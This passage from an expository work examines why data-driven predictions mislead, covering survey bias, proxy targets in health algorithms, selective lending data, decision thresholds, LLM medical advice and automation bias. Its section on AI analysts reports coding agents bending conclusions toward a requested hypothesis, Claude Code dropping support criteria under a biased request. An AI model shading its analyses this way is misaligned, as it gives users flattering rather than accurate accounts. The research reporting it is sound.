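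A larger sample can also be misleading when nothing about the system changes. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, using the CDC's count of people with at least one dose as the benchmark.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
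|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 percentage points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. It recruited people by post from a random sample of addresses and gave a tablet and internet access to those who had neither. The CDC's figure fell within its margin of error in ten of eleven waves. The Facebook survey's estimate was wrong, despite its tiny margin of error.

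Bradley and colleagues explain this with a formula for the error of a survey average:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × σ

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people who answer, and σ measures how much people differ, which for a yes/no question is at most 0.5. ρ is the correlation between being vaccinated and answering the survey, which is close to zero in a random sample.

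Suppose ρ is only 0.01. With about 255 million adults and 250,000 answers, the square root is about 32, so the error is 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A random sample of ten people would typically be wrong by about as much. To cut the error to one point through size alone, the survey would need answers from 51 million adults, a fifth of the population. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the real Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The global version had a similar problem in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that its average error there was 37% from about 25,000 responses, compared with 14% for a rival survey with about 2,700.

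Correcting this kind of error requires an idea of who is missing and why. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey under-represented them by nearly 20 percentage points and did not adjust for this. The Census survey did adjust for education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance contributed. More answers from the same sort of people would not have shown whether it did, because people who never answer are not in the data.

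Reinhart and Tibshirani, the statisticians who ran the Facebook survey, answered an earlier draft of this criticism in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They think it judges the survey by the wrong task, because they designed the survey to detect sudden local changes and compare places, and a constant bias does little harm to either. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did on one of its worst dates, and more than 70,000 early in the vaccination campaign. Bradley and colleagues point out that the bias was not constant, since it grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, and that the Facebook team had published national estimates. Both sides have a point, because the same answers can be as informative as a random sample of ten people for one question and of thousands for another. Neither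 side thinks that a large sample guarantees accuracy.

### Can only people reason against the data?

The management scholars Felin and Holweg go further than Andrews in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can believe something that the data seem to contradict, work out what would have to be true for that belief to be right, and run experiments that produce new data.

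Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and concluded that a flying machine carrying a person was impossible. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, also had no faith in flight. In 1903, the year the Wright brothers succeeded, the *New York Times* thought a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wrights divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They built a wind tunnel, tested wing shapes and found that the lift figures of an earlier pioneer, Otto Lilienthal, were too high.

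Felin and Holweg also imagine an LLM in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. Almost all of it put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so they think the model would have called Galileo deluded.

Their 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, applies the argument to business. It states that "any appeal to data is meaningless without some kind of theory" and gives Airbnb as an example. Investors and hotel experts saw no evidence that people would stay in strangers' homes. The founders reasoned that people might if someone solved the problem of trust, for instance with ratings, so they built a service to find out. The column also cites research finding that venture capital firms using machine learning shifted their money towards start-ups that resembled earlier ones. These start-ups were less innovative and less likely to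 achieve a major success such as a stock market listing.

The aeroplane illustrates why data need a theory. LeConte looked at the weight of birds because he assumed that weight was what mattered, while the Wrights looked at how birds position their wings in a turn. The example does not justify disregarding data. Although the Wrights rejected LeConte's interpretation, they studied the records of earlier attempts closely and collected better measurements than their critics had.

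The examples also benefit from hindsight. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be true, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. The Airbnb example has the same weakness, because founders whose unlikely ideas failed do not become examples. The venture capital research is stronger evidence because it covers many decisions, but it concerns tools that rely on resemblances to the past, so we can learn little from it about a system that can test an idea for itself.

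### The results of 2026

The column says that reasoning against the data and experimenting "cannot be automated". The 2024 article was more careful, conceding in a note that future AI might manage the kinds of reasoning it described as human. Part of the column's evidence was that AI systems failed simple puzzles. LLMs struggled to name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, or to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. They also did worse than people on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to be unlike anything in a model's training data.

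That evidence is now out of date. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched a newer test, *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Nearly 30 points depended on the set-up around the model. Even the lower score counts against the column's argument, because the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules by trying things out, which is a small-scale version of the experimenting that Felin and Holweg attribute only to people.

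Mathematics offers something close to a real test of the 1633 thought experiment. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A system that could only repeat the prevailing view would have answered 2. A month earlier OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate hard calculations. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

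AI has also become much better at forecasting. AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from the summer, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Human forecasters also have only the past to work from, so the column's objection that AI can only look backwards applies to them too.

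These results undercut the claim that only people can supply the theory, but they don't show that data need no theory. A proof starts from axioms, a forecaster has to decide which past events resemble the one in question, and an LLM begins with what people have written. The machines' theories may have come from people, through the training text, but that doesn't rule out the machines adding something new, as the Wright brothers did after learning from Lilienthal and others.

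### Why a proof is unlike a diagnosis

It would be a mistake to trust a model's judgement about a patient or a borrower just because a similar model has proved a famous conjecture. A program called a proof checker can verify that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, so how the model found the idea and how many bad ones it tried first don't matter. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, but after that, unlike a judgement about a patient or a borrower, the proof doesn't depend on any further facts about the world.

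A doctor has no such checker. Whether a patient has an infection depends on the patient's body, and a model's reasoning can be faultless even when the record it starts from is incomplete or mistaken. Sutton drew a similar distinction, telling Patel that mathematics is largely a matter of computation whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". A failed treatment may also do permanent harm, unlike a failed attempt at a proof. Even with a perfect forecast, the doctor would still have to judge how much risk of side effects is worth accepting for a better chance of recovery.

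Forecasting contests are closer to ordinary decisions because they concern real events, but every contest question eventually gets an answer that everyone can see. By contrast, if a bank's model wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, the bank makes no loan and never sees the repayments that would have exposed the mistake. To find such mistakes, it would have to lend to some of the people its model rejects.

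## How does the question people ask decide the answer they get?

A bank that learns only from the loans it has made finds out who repays among the people it approved, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. For every model, people choose what it will predict, which records it will learn from, and how to weigh one kind of mistake against another. These choices contain theory in the form of categories and causal assumptions. This theory falls short of a full explanation, but it can determine who gets a loan or a nurse's attention.

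### Predicting cost to find need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health problems. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used system using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if the software's score placed them in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

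The software did not use race, but among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This happened because the developers had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a proxy for the need for care, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place. Sicker people's care usually costs more, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps because poverty, distrust or discrimination kept Black patients from getting care. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

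Checking how accurately the software predicted costs would not have exposed this. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the forecasts were about equally good for both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in what they were trained to predict, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

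| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. A better-known increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, and no retrained model achieved it. The simulation repeatedly replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.

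Doctors had the final say on most patients but corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, about the same as the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the figure to 29.2%. The manufacturer later confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

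The right target is harder to identify. The programme was partly meant to save money, so predicting cost made some sense. The hospital also wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and even a perfect measure of illness would not reliably identify them, because some very ill patients may gain little from another appointment. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that who would benefit most is a causal question, which health systems avoid by assuming that the sickest patients do.

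Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, argues that anyone who chooses to work with numbers has to rely on proxies, and that each later stage is only as meaningful as the measurement it starts from. An employer who wants a model to find good employees, for example, has to use a recorded measure such as a supervisor's ratings. A better model would then predict the ratings more accurately, but would not necessarily be better at finding good employees.

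### Why asthma seemed to protect people

A model can predict something sensible and still mislead people about what to do. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their systems learned readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, according to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

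Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule linking asthma to fewer deaths, which they thought was probably a true pattern. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

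The rule was a good forecast of what would happen if doctors kept treating asthma patients in the same way. As advice about whom to send home, it could have killed people. In the notation used earlier for kidney stones, the records showed

P(death | asthma),

which was low because of the intensive care, while the hospital needed

P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)),

which was probably high. Testing the model on held-back patients would have made matters worse, because those patients had received intensive care too and the rule would have looked correct.

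The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose many interacting weights are very hard to interpret. On one set of data they scored 0.86 for distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with real patients. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could see that and change the weight. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

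Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. Patients with no result for a certain blood test also had a lower risk, which suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for people they judge to be healthy.

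A readable model helps only if the reader knows enough to spot a suspicious rule. Almost anyone would question the asthma rule, but the chest pain rule is harder to judge. It could be a side effect of good care or a fact about pneumonia. Nobody can tell which from the model alone, so someone has to find out how doctors treated those patients.

### The loans nobody made

The pneumonia researchers knew which of their patients had died, but a lender has no record of whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 600 fail to repay. The default rate among its borrowers is 5%. Among all applicants it could be anything from 3%, if everyone the bank rejected would have repaid, to 43%, if none of them would have.

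This gap can also distort what a model learns about the people who did get loans. Suppose 200 of the applicants had recently changed jobs. Loan officers telephoned them, approved only the 50 whose new jobs sounded secure, and kept no notes of the calls. One of the 50 defaulted, which is 2%, compared with 29 of the other 550 borrowers, or about 5%. A model trained on these loans would learn that changing jobs makes people safer borrowers, because the officers' screening made job changers look safe, much as intensive care had made asthma look safe. If the bank then replaced the officers with the model, it would start lending to the people the calls used to screen out.

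The bank can't assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same details on file, because the officers relied on something that was not on file. It could instead lend to some rejected applicants chosen at random, though it would lose money on those who defaulted. If the bank lent to 40 of the 400 and ten defaulted, it could estimate that 25% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, give or take about 13 percentage points. That would put the default rate for all 1,000 applicants at about 13%.

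### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

The right action also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a patient has an infection with probability *p*. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting when the patient is healthy, and let c_FN be the cost of a miss, which means doing nothing when the patient is ill. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × c_FP and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × c_FN. Acting is better when

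*p* × c_FN > (1 − *p*) × c_FP.

Adding *p* × c_FP to both sides gives

*p* × (c_FP + c_FN) > c_FP,

so the doctor should act when

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), and the doctor should act at any risk above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The formula also shows how much worse than a false alarm a miss must be to justify a given threshold. The invented hospital in the first section flagged patients with scores above 0.30, which makes sense only if a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital committed itself to that ratio when it chose the threshold, though it may never have discussed it.

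The ratio depends on what the doctor does next. A needless blood test does far less harm than a needless dose of a dangerous drug, so a single red flag cannot be right for both decisions.

The answer also depends on whose costs count. Suppose a bank loses £9,000 when a borrower defaults and earns £1,000 when one repays. A false alarm, rejecting someone who would have repaid, forgoes that £1,000, so the bank should reject applicants whose risk of default is above 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. If the bank also counted a £2,000 loss to each reliable applicant it turned away, the threshold would rise to 3,000 / 12,000, or 25%. An applicant with a 15% risk would then get the loan, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed.

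The formula works only if the score behaves like a probability, so that about 37 in every 100 patients who score 0.37 are infected, but some models produce scores that only rank people. The formula also requires measuring different harms on a common scale, and few hospitals would find it easy to say how many needless blood tests are as bad as one death.

### Twenty-nine teams and one set of data

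Experts given the same data and apparently the same question can still reach different answers. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not.

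The question doesn't specify which other variables to take into account, and the teams used 21 different combinations. Suppose dark-skinned players more often play in defence and defenders commit more fouls. A team that compares only players in the same position is asking whether referees treat similar players differently, while a team that ignores position is asking whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall. As with Simpson's paradox, the figures don't show which comparison to make.

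The split of 20 to nine slightly exaggerates the disagreement, since failing to find a significant difference is not the same as finding that there is none. Still, someone who hired only one of these teams could have heard either answer. Hiring a better team would not obviously have helped, because the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain why the results varied.

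### AI analysts on the same data

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the experiment with LLMs that plan, write and run their own analyses. They collected nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the football one. Every AI analyst received an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, but the analysts still disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a question about television news and political views, they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses as unsound, but the conclusions of the rest still differed.

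The analysts' choices are also hard to list in full. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from these analyses did not fit the researchers' fixed checklist, and one such decision was enough to change a conclusion. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that AI agents could reach different conclusions even when given the same task and data.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling the analysts that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but telling them to look for support made a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the data. Few honest users would write the most insistent instructions, which told the analyst to maximise the evidence by any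 means. But a user who keeps asking for another analysis until one gives the answer they want is doing something similar.

Detailed instructions can reduce the disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one of the 29 teams in the football study, their estimates clustered around that team's. The result covers only one method, but it suggests that some of the spread comes from questions that aren't fully specified.

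The wording of a request can also change the conclusion an AI system draws, even when its estimates barely change. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each system analysed the data 20 times. With a neutral request, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two of the 20 runs. When asked to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18, although its estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number rose only from three to five.

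Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out any rule for what would count as support. Under the biased request, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported. A reader who saw only the conclusions would have got a very different answer from one who checked the estimates. Telling the systems only that the researcher believed in the hypothesis had little effect. Human teams with anti-immigration views did produce slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams, so on this point the AI analysts were harder to sway than people.

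### What people leave out when they ask

People who use an LLM word the question themselves each time. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when those people are not doctors. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

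The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| LLM in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Much of the loss between the first two rows came from what participants typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the LLM was likely to cover.

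The LLMs also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Information was also lost between the LLMs' replies and the participants' final answers. The LLMs mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than the LLMs at separating good suggestions from bad ones. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used an LLM. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do, with 43% of all answers correct, compared with 56.3% for the LLMs alone.

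Participants were acting out a written case, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. But the scenario gave participants all the relevant facts, while a real patient might not notice a symptom or think to mention it. An LLM's high score on complete cases is therefore a poor guide to how well it will advise someone who types two sentences. If an important detail is missing, advice that fits the message may be wrong for the person who wrote it.

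### Asking for advice instead of an assessment

Users can also ask for advice without asking about causes. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four LLMs six business cases in which AI use was correlated with some improvement, but the data could not show that AI caused it. In one case, firms that used AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they could also have differed from other firms in size or industry. One prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and the other gave the same figures but asked for management advice. Okumura counted a reply as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause.

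Between 91.7% and 100% of each model's replies to the academic prompt were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of its replies to the request for advice. The models could still spot the problem. After a single follow-up sentence asking them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the share of cautious replies rose to between 73.3% and 100%.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the academic prompt asked about causes outright. In the experiment, the models raised the problem when someone asked about it and seldom did otherwise. That is still a serious weakness in an adviser, since the managers who most need the warning are those who wouldn't think to ask. Almost all the cautious advice came from one case, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In that case, 34 of 40 replies were cautious, compared with one of 200 in the other five cases, where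 the user wanted a recommendation or help in explaining one. With only one such case, we can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject. Another limitation is that an LLM scored the replies, though Okumura's own blind scores agreed with it on 90% of a sample of 50.

### Would a better model ask?

A good LLM can ask about symptoms that users leave out, as a good doctor does. Bean and colleagues tested three models from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. If newer models ask for missing information, users' omissions should matter less.

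Some tests have not let models ask clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined an exam-style test of how well LLMs judge the urgency of medical problems, in which the instructions ruled such questions out. Failing under those rules is weak evidence of how a model would do if it could ask. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of 11 models, treats "information needed" as the right response to some messages and records whether the model asks a question. For those messages, it counts sending the patient straight to a professional as unnecessary care.

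Follow-up questions help only if the model uses the answers well. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that when information about a patient arrives in stages, LLMs keep relying on the complaint that brought the patient in and fail to integrate later information. Bean and colleagues saw a different failure in two of their 30 conversations, where the LLM first made a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

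Developers might try to measure progress by having one LLM play the patient while another gives advice. When Bean and colleagues did this, the advising models did better with simulated patients than with real people, and their results with the two were only weakly related. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with real users to find out whether today's models ask the right questions and whether worried people answer them well.

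## Why do people and organisations treat outputs as authoritative?

If a user leaves out a symptom and an LLM never prompts for it, the LLM may give bad advice, but the advice does harm only if somebody follows it. People do follow bad outputs, sometimes with the contrary evidence on the same screen. Some of the causes are psychological. People have limited attention, checking takes effort, and an output can seem more reliable than it is because it came first, is worded confidently or comes from a system with a good record. Organisations can add to the problem by making it slow or risky to disagree.

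### Why people don't check

People can't attend to everything, and a decision aid is useful partly because it lets them attend to something else. This becomes dangerous when the aid fails without any visible sign. The students in Skitka's flight simulation probably missed the events the aid didn't announce because they had stopped watching the gauges closely.

Someone who remembers to check an output may still decide that it isn't worth the trouble, and they may be right. If a nurse needs five minutes to check an output and one output in 50 is wrong, the nurse will spend 250 minutes, or more than four hours, for every mistake found. That is too long if a typical mistake leads to a needless blood test, but well worth it if a mistake could kill someone. People rarely work this out for each output, so a habit of not checking that began with harmless outputs can carry over to dangerous ones.

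The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. It cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an online experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure labelled as an AI's suggestion. The researchers had prepared these suggestions by hand, so they knew which were wrong.

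They randomly varied three things:

- Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Some participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy.

The researchers then scored everyone on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

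Participants who had to type in a correct figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions but rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions only the uncorrected errors, which makes the extra effort sound more harmful than it was. Still, the extra step made people miss more errors while raising fewer false alarms, which is worse overall wherever a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

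The bonus made no meaningful difference, though it was small and few people could win it. Participants also didn't slow down when a suggestion was wrong, and spent about 55 seconds on each table either way. They caught 82% of misprinted figures but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Many probably accepted those errors because they didn't know the rules, so more effort would not have helped much. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions themselves misled people.

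Of the participants, 1,230 had answered a questionnaire about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, and the sceptics were more accurate overall. But the test favoured scepticism, because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%, and accepting every one would have scored 43%. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, which would reduce their accuracy more with a system that was usually right.

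### Anchoring on the first answer

Even people who check an answer can be influenced by it through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or suggestion one sees. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, but the median guess was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65.

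An algorithm's output is a much more reasonable starting point than a random number from a spun wheel, which makes it harder for people to notice that they have adjusted too little from it. A doctor who would have put a patient's risk of infection at 10% might see a score of 0.37, find some reasons to doubt it, and settle on 30%. The doctor has checked the output and disagreed with it, but 30% is still much closer to the score than to the estimate the doctor would have made without it.

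Anchoring may affect opinions as well as estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. The suggestions shifted the opinions in the text towards the chatbot's, and the writers' own opinions moved the same way.

### What a good record is worth

People tend to check less when a system has usually been right. This is partly sensible, since a good record is evidence of reliability, but a short record is weak evidence. A system that is wrong in 26% of cases still has about a one in twenty chance of getting ten in a row right:

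0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Relying on an AI system can go badly wrong even when its first suggestions are correct, as an experiment with mammograms shows. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

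| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists clearly relied on the suggestions, but the ten good ones may not be the reason, because the study had no second group that saw mistakes from the start. Beck and colleagues made that comparison and found that whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no difference to how people handled the rest. Three suggestions may be too few to create or destroy confidence, though. Hospital staff might use a system for years before it fails, and neither experiment lasted long enough to reproduce that.

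### Fluent wording and the trial of trained physicians

People often judge whether someone knows a subject by how clearly and confidently they talk about it. This works reasonably well with humans, since it is hard to speak in detail about a disease without knowing something about it. But it is less reliable with LLMs, which can describe a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one.

Fluent language may increase automation bias, but researchers have warned about this more often than they have tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces similar warnings to viewpoint and survey papers. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis as either a bare label or a polished paragraph and comparing how often they accept it.

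*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with errors deliberately inserted for three of the six cases.

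Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the physicians' reasoning scores on the three cases with errors must have fallen by about 28 points. That is a large drop for people who had just learned to be critical of AI. The trial had no untrained physicians, so the training may have reduced the drop without preventing it. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard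 on 72 physicians trained in AI.

Both groups of doctors had AI, so the trial measured the harm of adding errors to good advice and did not compare doctors with AI to doctors without it. Doctors working alone might have scored 80%, in which case the flawed advice made them worse, or 65%, in which case it helped them despite its errors.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from a colleague misleads doctors in the same way. They are right that the trial can't show anything special about automation, because it had no group of physicians who received the same wrong advice but believed it came from a person. The doctors may simply have followed advice from a source they had good reason to think was knowledgeable.

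The objection affects what we should call the error more than how much we should worry about it. A mistaken colleague misleads the few doctors who ask, and they may know that this colleague is weak on, say, heart disease. A widely used LLM can give the same wrong answer to thousands of doctors who don't know its weaknesses.

### How following a label can make it look right

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop trusting a bad system after seeing enough of its results. It reports two experiments with physicians recruited online, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. The physicians had to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 invented patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug, meaning that it was more likely to help them, and the other 30 as having low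 sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

The labels were meaningless, because recovery rates were the same in both groups. In the first experiment the drug worked, and in the second it did nothing. Afterwards the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

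| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high" label, which is reasonable if one believes the label. But this also changed the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, with the average treatment rates, the overall chance of recovery was

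P(recovery | "high") = 0.89 × 0.70 + 0.11 × 0.20 ≈ 0.65

P(recovery | "low") = 0.56 × 0.70 + 0.44 × 0.20 ≈ 0.48

So about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" ones. The label seemed right only because the physicians had acted on it. They could have discovered this by comparing only the treated patients in each group, since 70% of them recovered in both. The kidney stone example involves a similar mistake, where the mix of patients hid which treatment was better.

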